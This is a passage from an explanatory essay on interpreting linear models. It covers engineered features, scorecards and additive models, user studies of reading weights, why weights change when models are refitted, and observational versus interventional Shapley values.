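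Sample size also matters. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression to perform stably. A random forest may therefore miss a U-shaped risk in data from a few hundred patients, while a doctor who already knows about it can add a squared term to a logistic regression and estimate one extra weight.

An analyst can check whether her linear model is missing a feature by fitting a flexible model to the same inputs. If the flexible model is clearly more accurate on new data, the inputs contain something that her weighted sum cannot express. She can then try to work out what it is, as Boattini and colleagues did with the graph neural network. If the flexible model is no better, she may have all the features she needs, or too little data for the flexible model to find the missing one.

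## What engineered features do to the reading of a linear model

Feature engineering made the intensive-care model more accurate, but it also gave a doctor much more to read. Lipton and colleagues computed 20 summaries of each of 13 variables in each of four time windows, which makes 1,040 features. Logistic regression needs a separate set of weights for each of the 128 diagnoses, and each set has 80 weights for heart rate alone. A full printout would contain 133,120 weights, 10,240 of them for heart rate.

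### Eighty weights for one variable

Nobody could work through this model by hand, because they would first have to compute features such as the 75th percentile of blood glucose over the last 12 hours. But most of the features are easy for a doctor to understand individually, since any doctor knows what an average, a maximum or a trend is.

The weights are harder to understand than the features. A weight describes how the prediction changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed, but summaries of one series cannot change separately. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 100 in each of five hourly readings. Changing the readings to 100, 95, 110, 95 and 100 raises the maximum to 110 without changing the first reading, last reading, average or trend. But it also lowers the minimum and raises the standard deviation, which have their own weights in the model. If the standard deviation must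 also stay at zero, all the readings have to be equal, so the maximum cannot change while the average stays at 100.

Some of the summaries determine each other exactly. The features include the first reading, the last reading and the difference between them. Suppose the log-odds of a diagnosis rise by 3 for every unit by which heart rate has increased over the window. All three rows of weights below give the same predictions:

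| First reading | Last reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| −3 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 |

The study used a ridge penalty, which would give weights close to those in the last row because their squares have the smallest sum. A doctor who looked up "difference" would then find a weight of 2 and underestimate the effect. A one-unit rise in the last reading also raises the difference by one, so the total change is 1 + 2 = 3. In a window without gaps, the average, slope and intercept are linked in the same way, because a least-squares line always passes through the average value at the middle of the window.

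By the standard of decomposability that Lipton sets, most of this model's inputs pass and its weights fail.

### Features that help and features that hinder

Some engineered features make a model easier to read. A doctor will find a weight on "temperature above 38°C" easier to use than a weight per degree, because the first compares patients with and without a fever. The physicists needed a simulation to compute a particle's distance from the centre of its cage, but that distance has a plain physical meaning.

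Body-mass index, which is mass divided by the square of height, replaces two numbers with one that doctors already use. It also builds an assumption into the model. Since

log(BMI) = log(mass) − 2 × log(height)

a model that uses only log(BMI) forces the weight on log(height) to be −2 times the weight on log(mass). If that ratio suits the outcome, the analyst has one weight to estimate and explain instead of two. If it doesn't, the model loses accuracy and the reader cannot tell why. Adding mass and height as further inputs would recover the accuracy but spoil the reading, since nobody's body-mass index can change while their mass and height stay the same. The same feature can therefore be helpful in one model and entangled in another.

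Other features have no plain meaning even alone. Principal components, which are weighted sums of the inputs chosen to capture as much of their variation as possible, are a common example. The reader can rewrite a linear model that uses them in terms of the original inputs. If a component is 0.6a + 0.8b and has a weight of 5, it contributes 3a + 4b, so the reader can interpret the weights on a and b instead, though these may be unstable. A model that uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or a text, can't be rewritten this way because the network's calculation is not a weighted sum.

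### Who is reading

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue that a feature can suit one reader and confuse another. A developer who wants to improve a model needs the features in the form the model uses, such as standardised values. A social worker or surgeon usually wants quantities that describe the case in familiar terms.

One of their projects used a lasso model with over 400 hand-made features to give social workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for reports of possible child abuse. When the researchers showed the social workers how much each feature contributed, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the type of model or explanation. Some features were badly worded, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". But one expert objected to a feature whose meaning was already clear, so rewording it would not have helped.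 The model lowered the risk score when two parents had no recorded date of birth, and the expert couldn't imagine how that would protect a child. A missing date may reflect how the agency collects its records, in which case the weight could help prediction without describing anything protective.

In other projects, users wanted to see the raw data behind the features. Clinicians found an average heart rate more useful next to the recording it came from. Zytek and colleagues also distinguish whether users can trace a feature to its source from whether they can recompute it. A teacher can see that "test grade over time" comes from test grades, but not whether it is the slope of a line or the latest grade minus the average.

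These recommendations rest mainly on the researchers' experience in five fields, and they did not measure how much each property helps. They reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found only one that had measured how interpretable features were to users.

They recommend undoing some of the preprocessing before showing features to users. Converting standardised values back to their original units is harmless, as is combining a set of yes-or-no columns back into one category. Adding up related features, such as replacing counts of referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse with one total, needs more care. If the model gives the three counts different weights, no weight on the total can reproduce its predictions, because two families with the same total can have different scores. The analyst would have to refit the model with the total as an input, which forces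 the three weights to be equal.

### Scorecards and additive models

Lenders have long used scorecards, which divide each variable into ranges and give each range a number of points. According to Lipton, FICO trains its credit models by logistic regression on such ranges, including those for debt ratio and late payments. The points are the model's weights, rescaled and rounded. For example, a scorecard might give 40 points for a debt ratio below 30%, 25 points for 30% to 60%, and none above that. An applicant can find her range for each variable and add up the points. Because each range has its own weight, a scorecard can also represent risk that is higher at both low and high values of a variable than in the middle, which a single weight on the raw variable cannot.

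The boundaries then become the hard part to interpret. In this example, going from 29% to 31% lowers the score by 15 points, while going from 31% to 59% doesn't change it. Someone had to choose those boundaries, and different ones would give different points.

A generalised additive model replaces the list of points with a curve for each variable:

ŷ = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a series of steps, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) also groups the two together. The curves often come from an ordinary linear model with engineered features. In the earlier age example, the prediction contained two terms, −0.5 × age and 0.005 × age². Neither weight means much alone, because age cannot rise while its square stays fixed. But a plot of the terms' sum shows a curve with its lowest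 point at age 50, which the reader can see without looking at the weights. This works because both features come from a single number. Heart rate over 12 hours is a series of numbers, so no single curve can show the combined effect of the features that summarize it.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied how hard such curves are to read. Using 57 participants' ratings of 144 plots, they found that the number of kinks in a curve could predict how much mental effort people felt reading it took. An analyst can smooth the kinks away, but if one of them marks a real threshold, the smoother curve will hide it.

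An additive model still cannot represent variables that work in combination, such as the two drugs that each cure a different infection. One remedy is to add a term for each important pair of variables, shown as a coloured map instead of a curve, but this can make the effect of a single variable harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of a model of hourly bicycle rentals, in which the effect of the hour was spread over one curve and seven maps.

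The paper proposes a compromise called CALM, which gives a variable several curves and a simple rule for choosing between them. For example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 a.m., it adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

On 24 public datasets, CALM was never clearly less accurate than a standard additive model, and it was more accurate on 11. The additive model with pairwise maps was more accurate than CALM on 11 and less accurate on one. On average, CALM added about eight curves to the standard model, while the pairwise version added about 15 maps.

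CALM also uses the hour to choose the curve for temperature, switching between 6 and 7 a.m. When the hour crosses that point, the prediction changes by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve shows. A dotted line and an arrow on the plot mark this jump, but a variable that helps choose many other curves would have many such lines.

The researchers asked 25 people, about half of them advanced or expert in machine learning, how the bicycle predictions change with the hour. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with CALM's curves and 34% with the maps. The researchers did not balance the order of the two formats across participants, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the difference.

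### Grouping weights and naming concepts

When many features come from one variable, an analyst can add up their contributions and report the total. In the heart-rate example, if the first reading is 100 and the last is 120, all three rows of weights give a total of 60 (the second as −300 + 360, the third as −100 + 120 + 40). The total doesn't depend on how the fitting procedure divided the effect among the features, so it is safer to read than any of the separate weights. For one patient and one diagnosis, adding up the contributions from each variable reduces 1,040 contributions to 13 totals.

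The group lasso, which Ming Yuan and Yi Lin proposed in 2006, uses the same grouping during fitting. It penalises all the weights in a group together, so it can keep or drop heart rate as a whole. This shortens the list of variables, but the weights within each remaining group still can't be interpreted separately.

Unlike a weight, a variable's total applies to only one patient and doesn't give the effect of a one-unit change. It also doesn't show whether the peak or the trend mattered. Grouping features by variable doesn't address correlations between variables, such as heart rate and breathing rate.

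Images and text may have no meaningful measurements to group. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described an alternative, the concept bottleneck model. A neural network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a second model uses only those concepts to predict the species. If the second model is linear, its inputs have familiar names. An expert who sees that the network got the wing colour wrong can correct it and get a new prediction.

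The reader now has to trust that the network's values match the concept names. Suppose two species both have yellow wings, but the network gives "yellow wing" a value of 0.95 for one and 0.75 for the other. A weight of 20 and an intercept of −17 turn these values into scores of 2 and −2, so the linear model separates the species perfectly. A person would answer "yes" for both birds. The network's value therefore contains information other than wing colour, which researchers call leakage, and the weight of 20 does not measure the importance of yellow wings. Rounding each concept to yes or no would prevent this leakage, but the model would be less accurate if the named concepts were not enough to identify the species. Somebody also has to label the concepts in the training images.

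### What people can do with the weights

The apartment-price studies are the most thorough test of whether people benefit from seeing a linear model's weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first two, seeing two weights helped people predict the model's output, but seeing eight did not. Visible weights also made people in these experiments less likely to correct an absurd price.

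In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and could then revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the weights did no worse on the odd apartments, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each one. But people who saw two weights moved no closer to the model's predictions than people who saw an eight-input model without its weights. This matters because participants in the first two experiments would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had accepted the model's price.

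The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the step in which participants guessed the model's output, in case that guess had influenced their own estimate. As before, those who saw the weights corrected the odd prices less, unless they also saw the note about unusual apartments.

The eight inputs were simple, but one weight still illustrates the problem with entangled features. The model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which the researchers thought might have confused participants or looked like a mistake. With floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms held fixed, an extra room divides the same space into smaller rooms, so a lower price is plausible. A reader has to notice that all three are fixed to see this, and would have to keep track of far more with 80 summaries of heart rate.

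Experts can struggle to interpret even two weights if the model is logistic. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) gave 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan the weights of small logistic regressions and asked how the output would change when one input changed. Most participants got the direction right but could not work out the size. When a straight line cut off at 0 and 1 replaced the logistic curve, the share of correct answers about size rose by 23 to 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

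However, the researchers did not tell participants what kind of model they were seeing. Someone who knows the formula for logistic regression could calculate the answer, so the experiment tests what people can learn from published weights without an explanation. In credit and bankruptcy data, the straight-line version ranked cases almost as well as the original, but it turns every risk below about 7% into zero. In the flu example, vaccinated and unvaccinated young people, with risks of 2% and 4%, would both appear to have no risk.

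The benefit of a short list also depends on the task. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people bar charts of the most important features in two models of Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate. The charts showed from 1 to 19 features, and the number made no detectable difference. People who saw ridge weights chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw random numbers. Someone can follow a model's arithmetic without being able to judge its accuracy, so this result is consistent with the apartment experiments. The charts may also have contained little information about which model was better.

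Clearer presentation does not necessarily persuade people to use a model either. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals with the help of an additive model. Participants who saw the model's curves were only slightly more willing to rely on it than those who did not, and the difference was not statistically significant. Letting participants adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a clear effect on their willingness, whether or not they saw the curves.

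## Whether instability reflects poor understanding or a poor match with the world

The people in these experiments struggled even with weights that stayed the same. Refitting a model with different inputs adds another difficulty, because it can reverse a weight's sign. This instability may reflect readers' poor understanding of the model or the model's poor match with the world.

### Two diagnoses

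According to the understanding diagnosis, the reader is at fault:

1. Anyone who understands a model can say how its weights would change if its inputs changed.
2. Such changes regularly surprise people who use linear models.
3. Therefore, these people do not understand their models.

According to the mismatch diagnosis, the reader understands the model well enough but expects too much of it:

1. A linear model is a short formula, and nothing about the formula or the fitting procedure is hidden.
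2. A changed weight can surprise only someone who expected it to describe something outside the formula, such as the effect of a vaccine.
3. Therefore, the surprise comes from a poor match between the model and the world.

Lipton's remark about fragile weights fits the explanation that instability reflects a poor match with the world better than the explanation that it reflects poor understanding. Just before the remark, he mentions that one could describe the weights as "strengths of association between each feature and the label". His flu example shows that a weight also depends on the other inputs, so it is not a fixed property of a feature and a label.

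### What a computer can work out from the weights

Linear models are easier to understand than neural networks in one precise sense. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. The models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The linear model, a perceptron, answers yes when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold.

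Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for being an existing customer, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant with everything except a home gets 8 points. Ranking her answers by how much they support approval, then removing them from the top, gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Without the job she has 4 points, so one change is enough. The same ranking gives the smallest set of answers that guarantees approval. Her job and savings are worth 7 points, so she would be approved whatever her other two answers were.

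This shortcut works because each answer adds the same number of points regardless of the other answers. In a neural network, the effect of one answer can depend on the others, so a program may have to search through combinations of answers.

| Question about a decision | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of answers that guarantees it? | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
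| How many combinations of the unknown answers lead to a yes? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

The last question asks, for example, how many kinds of applicant with a steady job the lender would approve. With three unknown answers, one can check all eight combinations and find that seven lead to approval. With 50, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Linear models don't make this counting easier in general, but they do if the weights are small whole numbers or an approximate count is enough.

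Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability. Their results concern the worst case, and the ranking of models depends on the question. For decision trees, for example, the counting question can be answered quickly, but the question about the smallest guaranteeing set is NP-complete.

These questions are also about a model with fixed weights, whereas the diagnosis of poor understanding is about what happens when an analyst refits the model. For least squares, a computer can work that out exactly too. With 13 standardised inputs, the 78 correlations among the inputs and the 13 between the inputs and the outcome determine the weights of all 8,191 models that use at least one input.

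But one cannot recover the 91 correlations from the 13 weights of a single model. Someone who knows only those weights cannot predict how they would change after refitting, however well she understands the formula. The first premise of the understanding diagnosis is therefore false. She is surprised because she lacks information about the data.

### When computation is not understanding

One could object that a person may compute everything about a model and still not understand it. For example, a linear model might have a million yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 500,000. If every input is yes, a computer can almost instantly find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision. But that set contains 500,000 inputs, so nobody could use it.

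*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field's history and methods, similarly says that linear models with hundreds of inputs and complex interaction terms "are not that interpretable anymore". Meaningless inputs, such as principal components, make even a short model hard to interpret.

The objection is right, but poor understanding still does not explain instability, because a model can be stable or intelligible without being both. The weight on a principal component could be identical in every sample and still mean nothing to a doctor. Everyone understands vaccination and old age, yet the weight on vaccination changes sign when age is added to the model.

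Some definitions of interpretability make it harder to separate the two diagnoses. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a different survey with the same main title, defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints from its subject area that make its reasoning understandable. A credit expert might require that predicted risk never falls as debts rise. If a model breaks this rule, she may call it uninterpretable even though she can follow its arithmetic. Her complaint is partly about how well the model matches the world, because it depends on what she knows about borrowers.

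### A straight line through a curve

The mismatch diagnosis is easiest to defend when the true relationship is not a straight line. Suppose an outcome is exactly the square of its only input, y = x², with no noise. If the inputs are spread evenly from a to b, we can write each one as x = m + u, where m is the midpoint of the range. Then

x² = m² + 2mu + u²

Because u is spread evenly around zero, u² is uncorrelated with u and does not affect the slope. The best straight line therefore has a slope of 2m, or a + b.

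| Range of the inputs | Slope of the best line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −1 | 0.94 |
| 0 to 1 | +1 | 0.94 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 11 | 21 | 0.9998 |

Two analysts with data from different halves of the curve would report weights with opposite signs, and each model would fit its own data very well. Neither analyst would have miscalculated, and more data from the same half would only make each more confident in their result.

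Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations I* that when the average outcome depends on the inputs in the same way across populations, the least-squares weights depend on how the inputs are distributed if and only if that relationship is nonlinear. Two studies with the same inputs, outcome and method can therefore get different weights without contradicting each other. With one input, comparing the ranges would reveal the reason, but studies with many inputs could differ in which combinations are common, and published averages for each input would not show this.

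Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship also makes the weights vary from sample to sample, even without noise. The line through any two points on y = x² has a slope equal to the sum of their x values, so two random points with x between 0 and 1 can give any slope from 0 to 2. In samples of 100 points from that range, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 0.032. The usual formula gives only 0.026, because it treats the gaps between the curve and the line as random noise.

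The usual formula for standard errors can be much further off in real data. Buja and colleagues fitted a linear model of homelessness to 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. The weight on the percentage of industrial property was 0.905, and the usual formula gave a standard error of 0.321, so the weight seemed clearly different from zero. Resampling whole tracts, which doesn't require a linear relationship, gave a standard error of 0.577, and the evidence was no longer convincing. For median income, resampling reduced the standard error from 0.187 to 0.114. Curvature could cause these differences, but so could noise that is larger in some tracts than in others.

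### What the weight of a wrong model means

The statistician David Freedman doubted that correcting the standard errors was worthwhile, asking why applied researchers should care about the variance of an estimate of "the wrong parameter".

Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter is valid but needs a different interpretation. The slope between any two cases is the difference in their outcomes divided by the difference in their inputs. The least-squares weight is the average of these slopes over all pairs, with each pair counted in proportion to the squared difference in its inputs. For y = x² between 0 and 1, the slopes are all positive and average 1, so the weight gives the right direction. Between −1 and 1, the positive and negative slopes cancel to an average of zero, and no single number could describe the relationship.

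In a model with several inputs, the same interpretation applies to the part of each input that the others don't predict. The Los Angeles model had a weight of 4.6 on the percentage of vacant property. The usual reading compares tracts that differ by one percentage point in vacant property and match on every other input, but there may be no such tracts. In the alternative reading, the weight is an average over comparisons between actual tracts, after a linear adjustment for the other inputs. Both readings are awkward when worded correctly, as Buja and colleagues admit, but the alternative remains true even if the relationship is curved.

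*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) recommends treating every model as a best approximation. When a line is fitted to a curve, more data locates the best line more precisely but does not remove the gap between the line and the curve. In *Models as Approximations II* (2016), Buja, Berk and colleagues accept that an analyst may keep a misspecified model because it is interpretable. For y = x², a single slope of 1 may well be good enough for someone whose inputs always lie between 0 and 1.

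Fitting a straight line to a curved effect does more harm when other inputs can make up for the missing curve. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) took real health records with 79 inputs for 14,407 people and simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body-mass index. They gradually changed the effect of body-mass index from a straight line to a parabola. As the curve became stronger, a logistic regression with a lasso penalty put more weight on inputs that had no effect on the simulated outcome. This happened even at levels of curvature where the regression predicted as well as boosted trees.

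The likely reason is that some inputs are correlated with the square of body-mass index. For example, if very thin and very heavy people both see doctors more often, the number of visits can stand in for the missing squared term. The square is in effect an omitted input, so the omitted-variable formula applies to it. But the analyst can compute the square from data she already has, which she couldn't do with an unmeasured confounder. The simulation is therefore a good argument for checking for curved relationships, but a weaker one for Lundberg and colleagues' suggestion of replacing linear models with trees.

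### Weights that change although every model is correct

If a wrong functional form were the only problem, weights would stop changing once the analyst had the right one. They do not.

In Martin and Haufe's breakfast example, blood glucose depends on carbohydrate, diabetes and normally distributed noise. Their assumptions imply that the log-odds of diabetes are exactly a weighted sum of glucose and carbohydrate, with weights of 0.4 and −0.16, so logistic regression on both inputs has the correct form. Logistic regression on carbohydrate alone also has the correct form, with a weight of zero, because the probability of diabetes is 15% whatever the patient ate. Adding glucose therefore changes the weight on carbohydrate from 0 to −0.16, although both models give the correct probabilities for their inputs.

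The same can happen in least squares. If all the variables are jointly normal, the average outcome is a linear function of any subset of the inputs. In the example with two nearly identical inputs, x₂ has a weight of 0.58 alone and −0.70 alongside x₁, and both models would then be correctly specified.

"Mismatch" therefore covers two problems. A formula can fail to match the average outcomes, as a straight line fails to match a parabola, and a better curve solves this. A better curve doesn't help when the formula already matches the averages exactly but the reader wants to know something else, such as what would happen if a patient skipped breakfast.

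### Four causes of instability

Neither poor understanding nor a poor match with the world explains every case in which weights change. Sorting the cases by cause is more useful than choosing between these two explanations, because each cause leaves different evidence.

| Cause | Do predictions change? | Does more data help? | Which diagnosis fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed question | Usually | No | Mismatch between the weight and what the reader wants to know |
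| Too little information | Hardly, for similar cases | Yes, but it may take a lot | Neither |
| Changed description | No, if there is no penalty | No | Poor understanding |
| Wrong functional form | Little within the data, often a lot outside | Only if it covers a wider range | Mismatch between the formula and the average outcomes |

Adding or dropping an input changes what a weight measures, because the weight is then based on a comparison between different groups of cases. Suppressors are examples of this, as are similar inputs whose weights keep opposite signs even in very large samples.

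Weights can be unstable because the data contain too little information to determine them, even if the reader understands the model perfectly and its form is correct. This can happen when samples are small, when inputs are near-duplicates, or when an automatic procedure picks a different near-duplicate each time. The drift in Sharma and colleagues' weights as the ridge penalty grows is closely related, because accuracy is nearly the same across penalties. With more data, a physicist could detect smaller differences in accuracy, but would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for smaller weights.

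Instability reflects poor understanding only when it comes from describing the same model differently. For example, someone who is surprised that the weight on a drug's dose goes from −3 to +2 when age is counted from 50 has overlooked that the original weight applies at age zero. She can correct this mistake with algebra, without more data.

A wrong functional form is harder to detect than the table may suggest, because the predictions can look good until the model is applied to cases unlike those it was fitted to. The analyst can check for this by fitting the model separately to low and high values of an input and comparing the weights. For y = x² between 0 and 1, the slope is 0.5 in the lower half and 1.5 in the upper half, which makes the curve obvious even though a single line over the whole range explains 94% of the variance.

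Weights can change for several reasons at once. Of the three weights on vaccination in the flu data, +1.2 and −2 come from models that match the average risk of every group they distinguish, so they differ only because they are answers to different questions. The weight of −6 comes from a model without the product of age and vaccination, so it also depends on the mix of ages. If 80% of the people were old and vaccination rates within each age group stayed the same, this weight would be −8.4, but the weight of −2 would not change.

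Taking the logarithm of wages changes the question, because the model then describes a different kind of average. Splitting age at 40 instead of 60 changes the functional form as well as the description, so it also changes the predictions.

The equally good models that Breiman described can also arise for more than one reason. If two models use the same inputs and differ only because the sample is small, more data will eventually show which is better. More data may not settle the choice between models that use different inputs, because both can be correct. Both situations seem to matter in practice. In simulations by Klau and colleagues, larger samples almost eliminated the variation from sampling but not the variation from the choice of inputs. A Rashomon set can contain models that differ for either reason. It also never shrinks to a single model as the sample grows, because it includes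 every model whose error is within a margin the analyst chooses.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses Shapley values for linear models to argue that the right explanation depends on whether the user cares about the model or the world. Computing these values requires deciding what the model would predict if some inputs were unknown. The interventional method fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, while the observational method infers them from the known ones.

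For a linear model, the interventional value of an input is its weight times its distance from the average, while the observational values divide the credit among correlated inputs. The difference is large for the two nearly identical inputs with weights of 1.30 and −0.70, for example when both are normally distributed and equal 1.

| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
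| Interventional | 1.30 | −0.70 | 0.59 |
| Observational | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

If the correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 with the outcome swap places, the interventional and observational values both swap too. Each interventional value changes by 2.00, but each observational value changes by only 0.02. An analyst could conclude that the observational values are the stable quantity she wanted.

This stability has a drawback, because the observational method can give credit to variables that the model does not use. If a model uses only x₁, with a weight of 0.60, the method still gives x₂ a credit of 0.30, half of the total, although changing x₂ could not affect the prediction. Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a model of five-year mortality fitted to an American health survey. Body-mass index was not an input, but it received credit because it was correlated with inputs such as waist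 circumference. They point out that this can help reveal whether a model indirectly relies on a sensitive characteristic that its makers left out.

They then tested each method on a task that should suit it. For the interventional method, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers on a lending site would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the other. This result was almost guaranteed for a linear model, because an input's interventional value is exactly the change in log-odds from replacing that input with its average. The test confirms that the method describes the model, but it doesn't show that applicants could make these changes or that the changes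 would make them more likely to repay.

In the second test, Chen and colleagues looked for genes that affect a drug response. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by each kind of Shapley value. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, but observational Shapley values spread the credit across the group, so the other genes can also rank highly.

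The interventional values of an elastic net, which spreads the weights among correlated genes during fitting, gave similar results in seconds, compared with six hours for the observational calculation. For a biologist who can test candidates in a laboratory, either ranking is more useful than the lasso's own. But both also assign credit to genes that are merely correlated with the right ones.

Chen and colleagues observe that a linear model's weights are themselves an interventional explanation. Anyone who reads weights has therefore already chosen to be true to the model, perhaps without realising it. Their distinction explains why a lender and a biologist can both be right to want different numbers from the same model. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two methods as "a source of controversy".

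### Being true to the causes

Being true to the data does not amount to being true to the world. Observational values depend only on the model and the correlations, which are the same under many different causal stories. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) works out a version that takes the causal structure of the inputs into account. Applied to the two nearly identical inputs, it gives three different answers:

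| How the two inputs are related | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause affects both | 1.30 | −0.70 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0.95 | −0.36 |
| Each affects the other | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The result equals the interventional values if there is a common cause and the observational values if there is mutual influence. The weights and correlations are the same in all three rows, so an analyst cannot tell which row applies by studying the model or collecting more data of the same kind.

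Martin and Haufe go further and apply causal knowledge to the outcome as well as the inputs. They measure how informative carbohydrate would be if somebody set the patient's glucose to a fixed level instead of observing it. Under their causal assumptions, glucose would then carry no information about diabetes, so a large breakfast could not explain away a high reading, and carbohydrate correctly gets an importance of zero.

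That answer depends on knowing that diabetes raises glucose. Suppose instead that glucose caused diabetes and that breakfast affected both. The same data would then mean that carbohydrate protects against diabetes at any fixed glucose level, and that this benefit exactly cancels the harm it does by raising glucose. A doctor would dismiss this as far-fetched, but she would be relying on her knowledge of diabetes, because the weight is −0.16 in both cases.
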